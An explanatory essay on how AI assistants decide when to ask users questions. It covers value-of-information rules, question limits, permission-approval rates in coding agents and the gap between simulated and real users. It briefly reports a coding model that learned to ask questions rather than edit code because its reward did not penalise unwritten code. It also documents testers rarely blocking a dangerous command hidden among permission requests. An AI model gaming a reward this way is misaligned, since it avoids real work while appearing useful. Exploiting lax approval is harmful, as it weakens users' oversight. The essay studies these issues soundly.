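Silence is even weaker evidence of people's tastes. In the group without questions, about seven replies in eight contained at least one option the person would not have picked, yet fewer than one in five led to a request based on preference. Many people probably didn't mind, and others didn't know there was an alternative, because the reply mentioned only one option. Questions showed people both options and collected two answers every time. Asking is therefore still a better way to learn tastes than waiting for corrections. The likely loss from asking is in corrections of mistakes about things the user has already said.

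Suppose a traveller says they must be home by ten on Sunday evening. The assistant asks whether they would accept a stopover to save money, and they say yes. It then proposes a cheap flight with a stopover that lands at half past eleven, and the traveller, pleased to see the saving, approves it. An assistant that learns from approvals may conclude that the ten o'clock limit was flexible and ignore it on the next trip. The false evidence came from the approval, since the traveller had answered the stopover question truthfully. This error can therefore occur without acquiescence, the tendency to agree automatically when asked something.

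The same problem can affect a developer who judges questions by comparing how many replies users accept unchanged with and without them. In the experiment, questions raised that share by 14 points, but nearly two thirds of the increase came from faulty replies, which made up two thirds of all replies. If people reacted the same way to an assistant that makes a mistake in one reply out of ten, faulty replies would account for closer to a tenth of the increase.

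Training on users' reactions can also distort when a model asks questions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its coding model with rewards based on users' responses. The model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward. If questions also make people accept more faulty replies, training a model on acceptance would further reward asking, even when the answers were useless to the model. This is speculation, since Zheng and colleagues didn't train a model on their participants' reactions.

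### What 97% approval means

Far more data on approval comes from coding agents, which ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. A permission request differs from a clarifying question because the agent has already decided what to do. But as with a finished reply, it is tempting to accept the proposed action without examining it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier figure of 93%. Such rates can hardly distinguish careful users from those who click without reading, because careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were fine. Anthropic thinks that most of the requests are for safe, routine commands. If one request in a hundred is dangerous, a user who reads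 every word approves 99%, while a user who reads nothing approves 100%.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, so that it knew which request deserved a refusal. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked the command. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is some of the most direct evidence that people check less carefully as requests accumulate, but the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Unless the moment of the swap was random, those who had already seen 50 requests may also have been the fastest clickers from the start. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing most permission requests with an automatic check.

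People who approve without reading may still be supervising in other ways. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from judging each step in advance to intervening when something looked wrong.

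Developers' own accounts are similarly mixed. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 people answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approve at least one type of action without close review. The figure was still 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the code the agent writes. Someone can therefore check the agent's code carefully but not the actions it takes, and an approval alone isn't enough to tell which they checked. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

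Users do read some proposals critically. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents before starting work, compared with 3% of permission requests. A plan contains more to disagree with, so the comparison doesn't prove that people read plans more attentively. Still, a travel assistant would probably learn more from showing one complete itinerary than from asking for approval of each booking.

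The assistant could also make the itinerary easier to check. Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants should do extra checks on the parts of a reply that build on the user's answers, because users are least likely to catch mistakes there. They warn that only marking a topic as covered could make people check it even less. For the flight home, the assistant could print the requirement next to the fact it depends on: "Home by 22:00 on Sunday. This flight lands at 23:30." Someone who reads only that line will see the problem, and if they book the flight anyway, the assistant has better evidence that the limit was flexible.

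## Agents that ration their questions

An assistant can try to avoid the problems of long questioning by asking only when an answer seems worth the interruption. In 2026, several research groups proposed or tested rules for deciding when to ask. Their work concerns the last step, in which the assistant acts on the user's answers. It treats the burden of questions as a drawback for the user but does not consider that the burden might also make the answers less accurate.

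### Asking when an answer is worth more than it costs

Most of these rules start from the value of information, which is how much better a decision is expected to be after an answer than without it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned this idea from decision theory into a rule for language-model agents:

ask question q if V(after q) − V(now) > c

V(now) is the expected result of the best action, given what the agent currently believes. V(after q) is the expected result if the agent updates its beliefs on the answer to q and then picks the best action, averaged over the possible answers. The term c stands for the user's time and effort. The agent asks the question with the largest surplus and acts once no question has a surplus.

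Suppose a travel assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that its user wants a hotel by the sea and a 30% chance that they want one in the old town. If the right hotel counts as 1 and the wrong one as 0, booking by the sea is worth 0.7. A perfectly reliable answer would raise that to 1, so the question is worth 0.3, and if asking carries a penalty of 0.05, the assistant should ask. If it were 97% sure, the question would be worth only 0.03 and it should book without asking. But if, at 97%, the booking were non-refundable and a mistake were ten times as bad, the question would be worth 0.3 again, a difference that a rule based on confidence alone would miss.

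Dong and colleagues tested the rule on four tasks: guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, predicting which flight someone would choose and shopping from a vague request. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess. They compared the rule with agents that asked a fixed number of questions, or asked until their confidence was high enough. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. On the combined animal and disease tasks, with a penalty of 0.05 per question, it scored 5.01, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative.

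When each question carried a penalty of 0.20, however, the rule scored −0.96 on the same tasks, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. With correct estimates, the rule should never do worse on average than acting at once, so the agent probably overestimated how much its questions would help. Its estimates came from a language model, whose stated probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals.

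The framework can represent unreliable answers, because it includes the probability of each reply given what the user wants. If the answer about the hotel were right only 90% of the time, the question would be worth 0.2 instead of 0.3. But the rule doesn't make this probability depend on how many questions the user has already answered. The total cost is c times the number of questions, which Dong and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification and say could be replaced with a more realistic cost. A cost that rises with each question would make the agent stop sooner, but the agent would still treat the twelfth answer as no less reliable than the first.

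### Limits of one to three questions

*Ask Less, Ask Better* tests a blunter method, which is a fixed limit on the number of questions per task. It also replaces the flat cost per question with one that depends on the question:

attention cost = sum over all questions of (1 + reading effort + avoidability)

reading effort = 1 − readability / 20

avoidability = 1 − value / 10

A language model rates each question's readability from 0 to 20 and its value from 0 to 10, without access to the reply. A question gets a high value only if the conversation doesn't already contain the answer, the agent can't look it up, the task requires it and the user can supply it. A question with a readability of 16 and a value of 8 counts as 1.4 units, and the worst possible question counts as 3. Identity checks and confirmations that company policy requires don't count.

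Two annotators compared pairs of transcripts to test whether this cost reflects how tiring a conversation seems. When both conversations had the same number of questions, the annotators picked the one with the higher cost as more tiring in 75% of the cases where they saw a difference. Question length barely predicted their choices, while the value ratings alone predicted them almost as well as the full formula. When the numbers of questions differed, the annotators found the conversation with more questions more tiring only 62.5% of the time. This fits the survey evidence that the number of questions is a poor measure of felt burden, although the annotators only read the conversations and didn't answer the questions themselves.

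The main experiment ran eight models, from Llama 3.3 to GPT-6 Astra, on 382 tasks in retail, airline and telecom customer service and in online shopping. Each model attempted every task three times per condition, with GPT-5.5 playing the customer. Without a limit, the models asked 2.8 times per session on average and scored 49.4 out of 100 for completing the tasks.

| Limit | Cut in attention cost | Points lost | Share of all points kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
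|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 73% | 7.1 | 86% | 49% |
| Two questions | 52% | 4.0 | 92% | 71% |
| Three questions | 36% | 2.8 | 94% | 80% |

The last two columns differ so much because the models earned about 35 points without asking anything. Asking freely added about 14 points, and limiting the models to one question halved that gain. "86% of the reward" is correct, but it understates how much of the benefit of asking was lost.

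Questions beyond a three-question limit still helped a little, adding 1.8 points per unit of attention, about half the average of 3.5. A user who would give up more than about two points to save one unit of attention is therefore better off with the limit. The limit counted messages, not individual questions, and a typical message contained about two questions, so a user with a limit of three might answer six.

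Some models used their questions much better than others. GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than seven points per unit of cost, while no other model gained more than 3.3. On the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. A single limit for all assistants would therefore restrict those whose questions are most useful.

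Telling the models to ask sparingly cut the attention cost by only 16%, and an adaptation of Dong and colleagues' rule did not cut it at all. Among the questions the adapted rule approved, the agent's estimate of a question's value did not correlate with the judge's rating. *Ask Less, Ask Better* cautions that this result applies to its adaptation, not the original rule. But the result points to the same weakness as the losing score at high cost, since an agent can't weigh value against cost if it can't tell which questions are valuable.

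Checking each question against a record of what the user had already said was a better way to choose questions. It reduced the demand on users' attention by another 13% with little loss of reward. In the shopping tasks, it also blocked some useful questions because the agent mistook options on a product page for things the shopper wanted. A bigger problem in those tasks was that even the agents without a limit found out only 31% of the roughly seven requirements each request left out.

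### Busy users, unusual tastes and unanswerable questions

Someone who runs several agents at once may get questions from all of them. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this situation mathematically. Each agent can search old records for the missing detail, get on with other parts of its task, or ask a person who is only sometimes available and answers one question at a time. Every failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a traveller's seat preference is somewhere in their old emails, and that a search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 21% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 14% chance, so at some point it is better to ask.

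An agent with other work to do can benefit from asking early, because it can do that work while it waits. In 864 invented cases, a method that took all the waiting agents into account reduced a total penalty that included delays, searches, interruptions and the person's time by 18 to 31% compared with three common rules. The penalty does not include errors, because Wang and colleagues assume that the person's answers are correct.

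Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, weigh the burden of questions against how well an assistant serves people with unusual tastes. An assistant's best guesses about preferences it hasn't asked about suit the majority. The researchers tested the trade-off on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The assistant had to work out which two kinds each person ranked highest, and each question counted against it as much as 0.3 wrong guesses. Four questions gave the best average result. As the researchers gave more weight to the people served worst, the best number rose to nine and then ten. Here too, the assistant takes every answer as correct, so ten questions always produce ten correct preferences.

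A study of software repairs comes closer to measuring a decline in the answers. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from 500 bug reports and had language models question a simulated user before a coding agent attempted the repair. When the models asked more questions, a smaller share could be answered from the full report, and the repair rate levelled off. On a sample of 250 reports, GPT-5 asked 5.1 questions on average and the agent fixed 35.6% of the bugs. A much smaller model, trained to ask relevant and answerable questions, asked 3.0 on average and the agent fixed 36.8%. With no questions, the agent fixed 22.4%.

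The user was simulated, so tiredness can't explain this decline. The unanswerable questions asked for things a user is unlikely to know, such as the order in which internal components run. A real person asked such a question may guess instead of saying they don't know. If so, answers would become less accurate in a long dialogue even if the user stayed alert and willing, because the agent had run out of good questions.

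Correct answers can also become less useful if they arrive late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, researchers gave agents the missing information at fixed points during a task. In one group of tasks with an unclear goal, agents that learned the goal after 10% of the work succeeded at least once in three attempts 78% of the time. The figure fell to 39% if they learned it after 70% of the work, about the same as if they never learned it. In tasks with missing input data, agents did slightly worse when the information arrived near the end than when it never arrived (25% against 33%), though the samples were small. These results favour asking before the work starts, but that means asking the questions close together, and spreading them out might be easier on the user.

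### When following an answer makes the plan worse

All these models subtract burden from the result. It takes one more step to see what happens if burden also lowers answer accuracy.

Suppose a setting has two options and the assistant guesses the right one with probability p. It asks the user, whose answer is right with probability a. If the answer agrees with the guess, nothing changes. If it contradicts the guess, following it helps when the guess was wrong and the answer right, and does harm when the guess was right and the answer wrong:

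gain from following the answer = (1 − p) × a − p × (1 − a) = a − p

An assistant that knows how reliable the answer is can ignore it when a is below p, so the value of the answer is a − p or zero, whichever is larger. An assistant that always follows the answer makes the result worse whenever a is below p. The formula assumes mistakes are equally likely whichever option the user wants. If people tend to say yes, as in the aisle seat example, the assistant should trust a no more than the average accuracy of answers would justify.

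In the shopping study by Zou and colleagues, 81% of definite answers (those other than "not sure") were right under one condition and 87% under the other. The system chose questions that split the products roughly in half, so its own guesses at the answers would have been right only about half the time, and users' answers were well worth following. But an assistant that already guesses right 90% of the time would do worse by following answers of that accuracy. In the recommender study by Zou and colleagues, about 98% of definite answers were right, so even that assistant would have gained from following them.

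In an invented example, a travel assistant has to fill in twelve settings with two options each, and 80% of its guesses are right. The traveller's first answer has a 95% chance of being right, and each further question lowers that chance by 3 percentage points. The assistant follows every answer it gets and guesses the remaining settings.

| Questions asked | Accuracy of the last answer | Settings right on average |
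|---|---|---|
| 0 | no answers | 9.60 |
| 1 | 95% | 9.75 |
| 3 | 89% | 9.96 |
| 5 | 83% | 10.05 |
| 6 | 80% | 10.05 |
| 9 | 71% | 9.87 |
| 12 | 62% | 9.42 |

The sixth answer is exactly as good as a guess, and every later one is worse. After eleven questions the plan is only as good as if the assistant had asked nothing, and after twelve it is worse.

An assistant that assumed a constant accuracy of 95% would expect to get 11.4 settings right by asking about all twelve. If the burden of each question on the user were equivalent to losing 0.05 of a correct setting, an assistant following the value-of-information rule would ask all twelve. With the true accuracies, it would stop after four. If it instead asked all twelve and ignored the last six answers, it would still get 10.05 settings right, but the traveller would have answered six questions unnecessarily.

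Choosing which questions to ask helps more than choosing how many. Suppose the assistant is certain about six of the settings and guesses the other six correctly 60% of the time, so it is still right 80% of the time overall. If it asks only about the uncertain ones, it gets 11.25 settings right on average, even with the same decline in accuracy.

The averages also combine travellers who gain from questions with travellers who lose. Suppose each of the assistant's guesses matches what 80% of travellers want. Without questions, a traveller with typical tastes in everything gets a perfect plan, and one with unusual tastes in everything gets a plan with no settings right. After twelve questions, both get plans with 9.42 settings right. This supports Park and colleagues' case for asking more questions for the sake of people with unusual tastes, even if the answers get worse.

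The decline in the example is probably too steep for simple questions. It makes the last six answers 18 points less accurate than the first six, a drop the shopping study would almost certainly have detected. The steepest decline that study could plausibly have missed is about 1 point per question. At that rate, the twelfth answer would still be 84% accurate, and the best policy would be to ask about every setting, which would get 10.74 right.

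But the result also depends on how well the assistant guesses. If its guesses were right 90% of the time, a drop of 1 point per question would be enough to make it stop after five. It would get 10.8 settings right by asking nothing, slightly more than by asking about all twelve. As assistants get better at guessing from a user's past choices, even a mild decline in the accuracy of answers could make long questioning harmful.

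One experiment with real people suggests that extra answers can be worth having even when people find them tiring. In *Explainable Active Learning for Preference Elicitation* (2023), some participants labelled 15 recipes according to their tastes and others labelled 30. The second group found the task 34% more exhausting, but the system's score for predicting their tastes was 18.5% higher. The last 15 labels could still have been less accurate than the first 15, since having twice as many labels can make up for some loss of quality. The second group was also more tired when labelling the test recipes, so the labels used to judge the predictions may have been less reliable.

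### Simulated users who always know the answer

Most current tests of assistants could not detect a fall in the accuracy of users' answers, because their simulated users are given the right answers. The simulated user in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) answers strictly from a hidden statement of what the user meant, and dismisses any question that can't be answered from the background information. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) gives its simulated user a human-checked requirements document and adds personas based on real developers, such as one who makes vague requests and one who keeps changing their mind. The personas make the conversations more varied, but the answers still come from the document.

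Unless the simulator makes an error, its twelfth answer in such a test is as accurate as its first. In the invented example, the assistant would appear to gain from every question, even if real users' answers became worse than its guesses after the sixth.

Comparisons with real people show other differences. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer in the same 165 airline and retail tasks, with the same agent. The table compares people's figures with those of a simulator that differed noticeably.

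| | People | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Order numbers and similar details per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8b) |
| Messages that switch to a new approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |
| Tasks the agent completed | 63.6% | up to 77.8% |

Many simulators gave the agent more information at once than people did, and when something went wrong, they tended to politely try another approach when a person might have complained. The agent completed more tasks with most general-purpose simulators than it did with people. Prompting did not easily fix these differences. When the researchers gave one simulator a persona based on their findings, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

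*Lost in Simulation* (2026) also found that simulated users were too polite. Words such as "please" or "thank you" appeared in 39.2% of their messages, compared with 19.9% of people's. Simulated users and people sent a similar number of messages of similar length, so a simulator can match people on those measures and still behave differently.

Zhou and colleagues also asked people whether the agent had succeeded. People said it had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in a third of those that passed. They can be wrong, since they don't see the company's database. Still, *Ask Less, Ask Better* uses the same kind of automatic check in its customer-service tasks, so the 86 to 94% of reward that its agents kept under a limit may not match what customers would notice.

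Simulated customers also give in too easily. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in each conversation, a simulator read the conversation so far and wrote the customer's next message. Another language model then classified both the simulated message and the real one.

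The simulator matched the eventual buyers closely. But among people who didn't buy, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. The simulated non-buyers were also much more likely to be weighing the purchase (40.1% against 21.9%). When Chen told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient, the simulated customers became less keen overall, but the gap between buyers and non-buyers barely changed because the simulated buyers were now too reluctant.

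Despite its title, the study compares messages and doesn't count how many customers left, because it tested only points at which the real customer had replied. The customer-service tests that Zhou and colleagues used have no such departures either. Chen notes that the simulated customer in those tests ends the conversation only when it has achieved its goal, so an agent that has dealt only with such customers has never lost one by asking too many questions. In the shopping study, by contrast, many people stopped because they were tired of answering.

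Some simulators push back more than people do. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) uses real conversations in which an assistant had either challenged or endorsed something the user said, and compares the user's next message with a simulated one. Real users objected to 20.5% of the challenges and 8.2% of the endorsements, while a simulator based on a GPT model objected to 27.1% of both.

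This simulator reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant wrongly endorsed the user's position, the simulator objected 58% of the time, while real people objected 12% of the time. Testing with this simulator can therefore make an assistant that misreads its user look better than it is, because the simulator corrects mistakes that most people would let pass. Zheng and colleagues found that people became even more accepting of a faulty reply after they had answered questions. Two simulators based on Claude models and one based on a GPT model reacted to challenges and endorsements much as people did, so the problem varies by simulator.

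### What assistants learn from such users

Developers also train assistants on simulated users, and the differences between simulated and real users can affect how the assistants behave. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of the same small model with different simulators and kept everything else the same. One simulator was a language model told to play a user, and another was trained on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. Then 283 people worked on a piece of writing with two of the assistants side by side, choosing the better reply at each turn.

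Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score, measured with that simulator, from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained version only 51% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic simulator 58% of the time. Using a larger model for the role-playing simulator brought no significant improvement, while using a larger model for the realistic simulator did help on a benchmark built from real conversations.

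The experiment was about writing and didn't measure how many questions the assistants asked, but it is reasonable to expect a similar problem with questions. Training an assistant on users who always answer correctly doesn't teach it when to doubt an answer. Adding a small penalty for each question will teach it to ask fewer questions, but not to trust the later answers less.

More realistic messages solve only part of this problem. A simulator trained on real conversations can copy short or vague replies, but those conversations don't record what each person wanted. It therefore can't learn how often people's answers are wrong, or whether that changes from the third question to the tenth. Tests in which people play an assigned role have a similar limitation, because participants answer from preferences they were given in a brief.

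*Ask Less, Ask Better* also found that the benefits of rationing depend on how forthcoming the simulated user is. With GPT-6 Astra and a limit of one question, checking questions against the user's earlier answers raised the reward by 11.7 points when simulated users revealed only what the agent asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points when they followed the benchmark's original instructions. Nobody knows which simulated users behave more like real people.

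Until someone measures how accuracy changes with real preferences, developers could test whether the change matters for their own assistant by raising a simulated user's error rate by 0, 1 or 3 percentage points per question and checking whether the best limit changes. For many assistants, the best limit probably wouldn't change much at present. The agents in *Ask Less, Ask Better* asked fewer than three times per session when they had no limit, and even with the steep decline in the invented example, the third answer would be 89% accurate.
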